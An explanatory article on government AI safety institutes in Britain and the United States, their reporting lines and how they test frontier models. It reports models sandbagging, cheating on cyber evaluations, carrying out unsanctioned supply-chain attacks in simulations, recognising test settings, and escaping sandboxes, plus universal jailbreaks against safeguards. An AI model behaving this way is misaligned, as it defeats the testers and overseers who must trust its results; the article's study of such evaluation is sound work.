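# Government capacity to evaluate frontier AI models: national AI safety institutes and their reporting lines

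## What is a national AI safety institute, and why did governments set them up?

A national AI safety institute is a government body that tests frontier AI models, studies their risks and advises officials and ministers on its findings. Frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The United Kingdom announced the first institute in late October 2023, and the United States followed in early November. Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore also set up institutes, according to the OECD policy register entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026).

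Both of the main examples have changed their names. The British institute opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in February 2025; UK AISI abbreviates both names. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. From here on, CAISI refers to the American centre under all three names.

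### What governments could not check

In June 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then in charge of AI policy, employed about 1,500 civil servants. Only one was a frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience and had paused a doctorate to join. These figures come from the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), which the government had created to fix this shortage. The taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, also quoted Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said that May that nobody in government could get the technology right.

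*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for UK AISI, described "large insight gaps" between industry, governments, academia and the public. Most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, to no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. If a company told a minister that its new model would not help a bomb-maker or a hacker, the minister had to take the company's word for it. Developers also had no clear channel for telling the government what they knew, and competition law and trade secrets limited what they could tell each other.

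Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made two arguments for an institute. The first was that developers compete to build the best models fastest, so the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). This argument supports having an outside tester, which could be a university or a private auditor. His second argument, that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security", supports a state body specifically. The founding paper says such tests need very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a model's answer would help somebody build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps attackers find hard, and states keep much of that secret.

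"Only governments" is a slight overstatement, because the taskforce itself immediately sought help from outside organisations. These included the security firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release for the ability to copy themselves and adapt. But outsiders usually lack access to classified information and the authority to act on the results.

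The institute was also a way of putting off legislation until testing had given lawmakers a better understanding of the technology. Sunak said the UK would not "rush to regulate", since lawmakers could hardly write sensible rules for something they did not yet understand. Bracknell News reported that he said at the institute's launch that binding requirements would probably be necessary later.

### From taskforce to institutes

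The British government announced the taskforce in April 2023 and put £100 million into it. By September, Hogarth reported that the research team's collective experience at the frontier had grown from three years to more than fifty in eleven weeks. Adding up people's years of experience is a crude way to measure state capacity, but the starting figure shows how little there had been. Security officials were involved from early on. The first advisory board included the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, alongside AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano.

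Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, a week before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the institute on 2 November. At the summit's close he told delegates that "like-minded governments and AI companies" had agreed to work together on testing new models before release, as City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak* reported, but the agreement was voluntary.

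The United States announced its institute in the same week as Britain. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) tied it to an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed days before, and to NIST's long history of writing standards. The institute's first tasks were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks. The United States was adding testing to an existing standards agency, while the British institute grew out of a research team that wanted models to test.

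UK AISI had begun testing models before their release by February 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's own record. That April it signed an agreement with its American counterpart to run joint tests, and by the end of the year the two had tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together.

### What changed with each change of name

UK AISI's first official mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI advanced faster than expected. Its remit was wide, and its founding paper listed psychological harm, biased outputs, discrimination and effects on democracy alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

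In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had since taken office, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the name "better reflects" a focus on risks with security implications.

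Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping a subject that the founding paper had included. One critic quoted by UKAuthority objected that the government had "explicitly cut" attention to bias from the institute's scope, leaving a range of harms unaddressed. The OECD entry says the same change broadened the mandate to include AI-enabled cyber threats, but the founding paper already covered those. The critic's account is therefore more accurate, since the remit narrowed apart from the work on crime. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute said its mission was to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and that it also develops and tests mitigations.

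The American institute's mission changed more. In May 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* based the institute's work on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Thirteen months later, under President Trump, the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research. The new list of tasks does not include the word "safety". CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test for national-security risks. It would now also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in adversaries' systems, and guard against "burdensome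 and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a continuation of the "core mission under a new name", in a statement published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025) saw it as a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. Carson is right that the testing survived, but the office must now argue America's case against foreign rules as well as find dangers in American models, and the 2024 vision did not include that second purpose.

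The autumn 2026 change was almost entirely in terminology. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, the order left existing legal definitions unchanged. That November, the mission on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page matched the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

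### Four jobs that people confuse

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, draws a comparison with car safety. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data, and sets national standards. It both tests and regulates, whereas those jobs are separate for frontier AI.

Testing means finding out what a model does. Setting standards means writing down how to measure or secure models so that different people do it the same way. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. Advising means telling decision-makers what the results imply. Regulating means making rules that companies must obey and penalising those that don't.

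| Job | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Yes, before and after release | Yes; it leads the government's unclassified evaluations |
| Setting standards | Not formally; it promotes good practice in evaluation | Yes, but voluntary ones, with the rest of NIST |
| Advising decision-makers | Yes; this is its stated purpose | In part; it works with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
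| Regulating | No | No |

The UK institute cannot fail a model, although Sunak's phrase about homework suggests an examiner who can. In the founding paper, the UK government said that the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. The American arrangements are also voluntary, including the framework for testing models' hacking abilities that the White House completed in August 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

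An institute's findings therefore take effect only when the developer or someone in government acts on them. This is why its reporting line matters, meaning the chain of officials and ministers who direct the institute and pass on its findings. The 2023 taskforce had a short reporting line. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the secretary of state at DSIT, while the department's top civil servant was accountable for the money and its ministers answered to Parliament. The UK and US reporting lines have both changed since then. By November 2026 UK AISI was part of the Cabinet Office, and, according to the Associated Press, CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

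### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can prevent it from doing. In the British founding paper, the term expressly does not mean a pass/fail test. Two sorts of evaluation matter most for national security. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause serious harm, such as by carrying out a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. A safeguard test measures how well the protections against misuse work, for instance whether the model refuses a harmful request and keeps refusing when the user disguises it.

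A benchmark called DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISI, shows why a government wants to test both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. It consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports the results. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dual-use, it usually answered anyway. The researchers expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they did not find this pattern. Accuracy scores alone would not have revealed these weaknesses in the safeguards. Neither set of results shows what a novice could do in a laboratory with a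 model's help. Specialists use the term "uplift" for what a model adds to what a person already knows.

Pre-deployment access is access to a model before its developer releases it to the public. The tester's findings can then influence the release, or at least the safeguards that go with it. A test after release can still inform ministers.

### Which risks count

UK AISI and CAISI both test for cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, which come up often in this work. In cybersecurity, the worry is that a model could help people break into computer systems or do it for them. With chemical and biological weapons, the worry is that a model could supply expertise that would-be attackers lack.

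The third, loss of human control, divides them. The British founding paper describes systems that people can no longer effectively constrain, and lists the abilities to watch for: deceiving human operators, replicating autonomously, and adapting to attempts to intervene. In 2023 Sunak placed loss of control among "the most unlikely but extreme cases". The government still raised it after the institute's change of name. Ten days after the Munich speech, it told the UK Parliament in a statement that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the institute would be critical in dealing with these risks.

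CAISI's mission directs it to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is open-ended but doesn't mention loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" seems intended to discourage work on speculative risks. The case for that caution was stronger in June 2025 than it is now. Rogue AI agents breached several companies weeks before the White House completed its hacking tests, and in September 2026 Trump asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" after reports that systems had escaped their makers' control. An agent that breaks into a company on its own initiative is both a cyber risk and a control risk, so CAISI may well end up studying loss of control as part of its cybersecurity work.

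## How does an institute test a model for national-security risks?

Suppose a minister asks whether a new model would help a small criminal gang break into a hospital's network. An institute cannot test this with a real attack, so it chooses tasks that stand in for one, runs the model on them, and uses the scores to estimate how much the model would help the gang.

Voluntary American guidance covers the middle part of a national-security test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, NIST AI 800-2, about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises the draft's three stages: define the objectives and select benchmarks, run the evaluation, then analyse and report the results. In a national-security test, testers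 also describe the threat before choosing tasks, and they find out how well people do without the model. After the scoring, someone has to say what the result means for the country.

### From a threat to a set of tasks

A useful threat description names the attacker, the target, the attacker's money and skills, and the point at which the attack would normally fail. For example, a criminal gang might be able to buy stolen passwords but have no one who can get from one infected computer to the rest of the network. Better scam emails would barely help this gang, so the tasks should test whether a model can take over a network by itself, which would remove the gang's main obstacle.

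Cyber evaluators often use capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieves a hidden piece of text. These are easy to run and score, but each covers only a small part of an attack. Evaluators also use cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a long series of steps. In early 2026 UK AISI tested seven models on two custom-built ranges. By that spring OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. A model's results can differ between the two formats. For example, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag challenges and "significant improvement" on multi-step attacks.

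Next, the testers establish a human baseline by having people of known skill attempt the same tasks and recording how many they finish and how long they take. Without a baseline, a minister cannot interpret a score of 50%, because the tasks might be ones that any competent student could do or ones that most professionals would fail. Baselines also let evaluators measure progress by task length, usually the time a human expert would need. UK AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months, and that the doubling has sped up. The institute calls the set of tasks behind this result "narrow", so the trend may not hold for every kind of hacking.

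### Bringing out the model's full ability

A model's score depends heavily on how the testers run it. In a process called elicitation, they try to bring out the model's full ability by writing good instructions, giving it the tools a hacker would use, and allowing it enough computing time and attempts. They may also need a version of the model without its usual refusals, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed.

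A model's test results can depend on how much computing time it gets. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that a model can read and write during a task. UK AISI and the security company Irregular found that evaluators need to set high caps to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks. In a later study, the institute found that raising the cap changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, and how fast frontier models appeared to improve. An institute that sets a low cap could therefore underestimate both what today's model can do and how fast models will improve.

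The number of attempts matters as much. If a model succeeds in 10% of independent attempts at a task, the chance that it fails twenty times in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so it has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would therefore report that the model usually fails if they allow one attempt, but that it usually succeeds if they allow twenty.

How many attempts a test should allow the model depends on the attacker it simulates. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws on their own computer can let the model try all night unnoticed, but someone trying to get into a live hospital network may set off an alarm after a few attempts.

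The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the other nine also averages 10%, but extra attempts won't raise its score. So testers need results for each task over several runs, as well as the average.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Better prompts and bigger budgets would not necessarily overcome this. UK AISI has used an exercise called an auditing game to evaluate ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

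### Scoring and uncertainty

A computer can check whether a model has found the right flag, but a human expert or another AI model has to grade long answers about laboratory work. NIST lists how to use AI judges reliably among the open questions in AI measurement, and UK AISI has published a statistical framework for checking them. Testers also have to read records of what the model did, because it may have reached the right answer by cheating. UK AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

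Suppose officials decide beforehand to act if a model can solve more than 40% of tasks of a certain kind. The institute gives the model 60 such tasks, and it solves 30. The observed rate is 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 60), or about 6.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 37% to 63%. Because this interval includes 40%, the institute cannot tell whether the model exceeds the threshold. If the observed rate stayed at 50%, the institute would need about 97 tasks for the whole interval to lie above 40%.

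Running the same 60 tasks repeatedly doesn't show how a model would do on other tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. If the model solves the same 30 tasks on every run, the testers know its benchmark accuracy exactly. But a different 60 tasks might be easier or harder, so the interval of 37% to 63% still applies to its generalised accuracy. An official worried about real attacks needs generalised accuracy, because those attacks won't be limited to the tasks the institute tested.

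Keller and colleagues propose using a generalised linear mixed model, a standard technique in other sciences that few AI evaluators use. It estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the work, describes a trial on results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. The estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. The method requires more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

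It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems, but answered individual table questions more consistently. Consistency matters for the attempt budget because repeated attempts help most where a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task.

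Another NIST result complicates the use of a human baseline. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models. A model may complete a task that most people can't, or fail one that most people can complete. Statistical methods also can't correct for a poor choice of tasks. The interval covers questions similar to those in the set, and judging whether real attacks resemble them requires expertise in attacks.

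### Writing a judgement

A bare score of 50% is of little use to an official. It would be more useful for the institute to report that, with a stated budget and up to twenty attempts, the model solved about half of the network tasks that take a specialist a day. The institute would also report that it cannot yet tell whether the model passes the threshold, and that about 40 more tasks would probably settle the question. The official can then decide whether to wait for those results.

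Test reports need to word successes and failures differently, because one genuine success shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, while a failure shows only that these testers, with this budget, did not get it to succeed. Anyone arguing that a model cannot do something dangerous therefore has to show that the testers tried hard. In 2024, UK AISI published a template for making this argument about hacking. The template covers part of a safety case, the engineering term for a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use.

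### Chemical and biological tests need people

For chemical and biological weapons, evaluators usually have in mind an attacker with limited training, and much of the difficulty lies in physical laboratory work. Question sets such as DualChem give a quick indication of what information a model can provide. To find out whether the model helps anyone, researchers run an uplift study, in which volunteers attempt a harmless task that needs similar skills. They randomly assign volunteers to work with or without the model and compare the results. The group without the model, which often has ordinary internet access, is the human baseline. Without random assignment, the more skilled volunteers might all choose the model, and their skill would look like uplift.

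*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) applies an established framework of four kinds of validity and adds a principle on transparency and repeatability. In a weapons study, meeting the four kinds of validity means showing that the data can statistically support the conclusion, that the model caused the difference, that the task measures the skill it stands in for, and that the result would apply to real attackers.

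Recruiting enough volunteers is hard. If 6 of 30 volunteers succeed without the model and 12 of 30 succeed with it, the success rate has doubled. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +43 percentage points, so chance could still explain the difference. A study of this size that finds "no significant uplift" may easily have missed a large effect.

The findings also become outdated as models improve. In 2025, language models failed to uplift novices in a laboratory study by the organisation Active Site. One explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire only by doing the work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' transcripts and found that the models had also frequently given incorrect advice. At one point where a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method,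 a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

Bad advice was part of the barrier, and better models could correct that even if they did little to supply missing tacit knowledge. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A novice may still be unable to carry out correct advice, and only a new laboratory study could show whether novices now succeed.

It is also getting harder to find a control group. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more software developers were refusing to take part in studies by METR, a non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the study underestimates its effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up, and it could not reliably time people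 who ran several AI agents at once.

One way around the problem is to give every participant a model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design measures how much more a new model helps than an old one, but not how much either helps compared with working without a model. That may be enough for an institute that has already assessed how dangerous the old model is, but without that assessment the comparison has no known baseline.

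American guidance on these tests is still provisional. On 24 November 2026, NIST opened the initial public draft of SP 2400-801 for comment until 22 February 2027 (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The draft's recommendations may change, and evaluators will have no final text before the comment period ends.

### When the model itself is the threat

Loss-of-control tests have no human attacker. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST's CAISI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, officially defines the control incidents that testers look for. An agent here is an AI system that uses tools and acts on its own to pursue a goal. In a control incident, agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or security measures their operator has set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator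 nor an attacker directed the actions.

Some of these tests still measure ability. UK AISI built RepliBench, which tests skills a model would need to copy itself without help, and SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether a model can break out of a sandbox, the sealed environment where testers run it. In these tests, testers want to elicit the strongest performance they can from the model.

Other tests measure what a model tends to do when it has the chance. Strong elicitation would spoil these tests, because an attack the model was pushed towards does not show what it would do uninstructed. Testers therefore build a realistic situation, give the model an ordinary job and see what it does. The natural comparison is with earlier models. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (which reach a target through software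 it relies on) more often than previous OpenAI models had.

The statistics are different too, because rare behaviour matters. If a model does nothing wrong in 300 independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour is still about 1%. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand runs would probably show no misbehaviour in 300, but would misbehave about a thousand times in a million uses.

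These figures also depend on the model behaving in a test as it would elsewhere, which is doubtful when it can work out where it is. UK AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and took steps to hide its surroundings. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator. Models that recognise a test may behave better in it, so a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

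### Testing the safeguards

A safeguard test measures how hard it would be for an attacker to get the model's help. Skilled testers try to get the model to answer requests that the developer intends it to refuse. They record how long this takes, how much expertise it requires, whether the same approach works for many requests, and whether the developer's monitoring detects it. They also check the quality of the answers, because a model may stop refusing but still give useless instructions.

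A safeguard test therefore estimates how much effort it takes to get past a model's safeguards, rather than giving a pass or fail. That effort can fall as attackers improve, even if the model does not change. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. These jailbreaks get past a model's safeguards across many requests. Earlier safeguard results may now be too optimistic.

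Safeguards are easier to bypass on open-weight models, whose developers publish the numerical parameters that make them work. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 UK AISI found that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that users might be able to undo the protection with further training.

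### A published assessment: DeepSeek V4 Pro

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* describes how CAISI tested an open-weight Chinese model in April 2026. CAISI ran the model on hardware it rented, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. It first reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond to check the set-up. It chose nine benchmarks before seeing the results, so that it could not pick the ones that suited a conclusion. They covered cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

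| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software, not public) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning, not fully public) | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
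| Overall ability score | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

The overall score comes from item response theory, a method psychologists developed for marking exams. CAISI gave each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. On CAISI's published scale, every 200 points multiplies the odds of success by three. Opus 4.6 is about 200 points ahead of DeepSeek V4, so it should solve about 75% of the tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek, which multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so it should solve about 93% of those tasks. The margins are 95% intervals. Those for DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini overlap, and their scores are too close to rank the two with confidence.

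CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had been out for about two months. The disagreement comes largely from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 beat Opus 4.6 on the public mathematics tests but trailed it by 16 and 17 points on the two tests that CAISI described as held out from the public.

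A model can learn the answers to public questions in training, which might explain some of that pattern. But DeepSeek was also 14 points behind on the cyber tasks, which CAISI took from an existing training platform, so this cannot explain all of it. The mathematics tests were also too easy to separate these models, which all scored 90% or more. CAISI's estimate is the more credible of the two, but outsiders cannot repeat the part that uses PortBench.

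The eight-month figure is a poor measure of danger. Cyber counts for a fifth of the overall score, and none of the nine benchmarks measures whether a model can help with biological or chemical weapons. Looking only at cyber, UK AISI found in July 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Officials planning defences against hackers should give more weight to the British estimate, under which they would have less time to prepare.

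CAISI capped each cyber task at a million tokens, weighted by type. Given what UK AISI found about budgets, an attacker who used more tokens might well do better than 32%. A lower price lets an attacker afford more attempts. NIST's earlier *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones on both cost and performance. By April 2026, DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, by as much as 53%.

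NIST has since published more work on Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and its successor GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. CAISI and UK AISI also tested Kimi K3 together and found it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

### From a capability to a risk

A model that scores highly on one dangerous task may add less risk than a model that scores modestly on another, because the added risk also depends on which step of an attack the model makes easier. In an invented example, an attack has three independent steps, and a novice has a 20%, 50% and 2% chance of completing them, so the whole attack succeeds 0.2% of the time. A model that raises the first probability to 60% triples the total to 0.6%. A model that instead raises the third to 20% increases the total tenfold, to 2%, because that step is the bottleneck, even though the gain on the step itself is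 smaller (18 percentage points against 40).

How much a model helps an attacker depends on who the attacker is. A state weapons programme already employs specialists, so it learns little from a model's chemistry answers, though it may value a tool that lets it attack a thousand networks at once. A lone novice has more to learn, but may lack money, equipment, materials or the patience for months of failed attempts. The number of people who might try also matters, because a success rate of 0.6% is more worrying with a thousand would-be attackers than with two.

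Restrictions on what attackers can obtain may also become less effective as models improve. Some developers of specialised biological AI tools limit who may use them. In October 2026, UK AISI tested whether general coding agents could rebuild such tools from limited published information. The more capable agents are of doing this, the less protection the restrictions provide.

The risk a model poses also depends on how well its targets are defended. A test on a range with no one watching for intruders measures whether a model can attack an undefended network, but a well-run bank defends its network. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, which UK AISI has studied with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's public cyber defence body. The hospital in the minister's question may be slow to install repairs, so the same model can threaten the hospital while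 posing little danger to the bank.

Classified knowledge helps most with these questions about attackers and defenders. Intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to acquire a weapon, where past programmes got stuck, and which weaknesses in important networks remain unfixed. An institute can use this to test the steps that hold attackers back and to set a threshold that corresponds to a real danger. Otherwise, evaluators have to guess from published history, and may spend months measuring a step that no attacker finds difficult. CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, but NIST directs it to develop its methods with the intelligence agencies and others.

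When a threshold is secret, as the American one for hacking ability is, outside scientists cannot check whether it is set correctly, and a developer may not know how close its next model will come to it. Intelligence about attackers can also be incomplete or wrong, and secrecy means fewer people can notice. An institute can reduce these problems by publishing its general methods and its results on harmless tasks, and keeping secret only the details that would help an attacker.

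## What access to models does an institute need?

The developer of a closed model decides what an outside tester can do with it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into the model itself, information about it, and time to test it. An institute that has a week with a model that never refuses can measure the model's hacking ability. But if the developer tells the institute nothing about the safeguards, it may spend much of that week rediscovering weaknesses the developer already knows about.

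### From the public product to the weights

An institute with only an ordinary customer account can check whether a model refuses dangerous requests and whether known jailbreaks work. It cannot find out what the model is capable of, because a refusal to explain how to make a toxin looks the same whether or not the model could have explained it. Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send, may also leave too few runs for a reliable estimate.

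To measure what a model can do, testers need a version with its safeguards removed, which developers call "helpful-only". Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes a series of versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack against the weakest version and then refine it against stronger ones. Testers still can't tell from a helpful-only model's score why it failed a task.

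Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading these steps can help an institute tell whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because it didn't try. If a model fails to take over a test network, its chain of thought may show that it misread a file at step nine, or that it decided not to try. Only the misreading would be evidence of limited ability. The chain of thought is not a complete record of how the model reaches its answer, so a harmless-looking one is weak evidence that the model did its best.

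OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that UK AISI tested protections against biological misuse with access to helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy guidance, and the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off its system for banning accounts. This helped UK AISI find real flaws that an ordinary attacker would have found much harder to discover, so the findings are a poor guide to how soon an attacker would discover them.

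A company's internal documents on its evaluation methods and results let testers judge whether it tried hard enough to bring out the model's full ability. Testers can also learn from training information whether the model has already seen a benchmark's answers, or whether the developer left dangerous biology out of the training data. Anthropic gave government testers details of its safeguard design, known vulnerabilities and the specific requests its policy prohibits. However, testers often cannot verify what a company tells them, so documents are most useful alongside deeper access to the model.

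The deepest access is to the model's weights. Developers can also grant partial access to the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a particular short, dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while one with log-probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear.

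With full access, testers can examine the model's internal signals as it works. They can also retrain it to measure how much retraining it takes to undo the safeguards, which matters if someone might steal the weights. But the weights alone don't show what the company lets the model do or how the company supervises it.

Charnock and colleagues suggest limited access for minor updates, partial access to the model's internals for large jumps in capability, and full access when a release decision depends on the results. Matching access to risk would save effort, but someone has to judge the size of the jump before testing starts, and the tests are partly meant to measure it.

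### Days or weeks

UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The time for other outside evaluations has ranged from none before release to more than 20 working days, according to Charnock and colleagues.

In a few days, an institute can run automated benchmarks it has already prepared, try known jailbreaks, and compare the results with those for earlier models. It needs weeks to write new tests for abilities it did not expect, or to find out whether a failure came from the model or from a fault in the test. A laboratory uplift study would probably take longer still, because the institute has to recruit and train volunteers.

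Safeguard testing also benefits from repetition. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. A single week before launch leaves little time for this cycle. Both companies concluded that sustained work finds more than a single test. They have an interest in presenting the partnerships as a success, but a second attack does show whether the repair worked.

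After an institute tests a model through early access, the developer may change the model or its safeguards. The institute therefore also needs time with the final version. It should keep access to that version after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the test.

### What testing before release misses

Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). By the time an institute receives a model for final checks, the company may already have used it for months to write code and run experiments. Some models never go on sale. Even a released model may have fewer filters or wider permissions inside the company than outside it.

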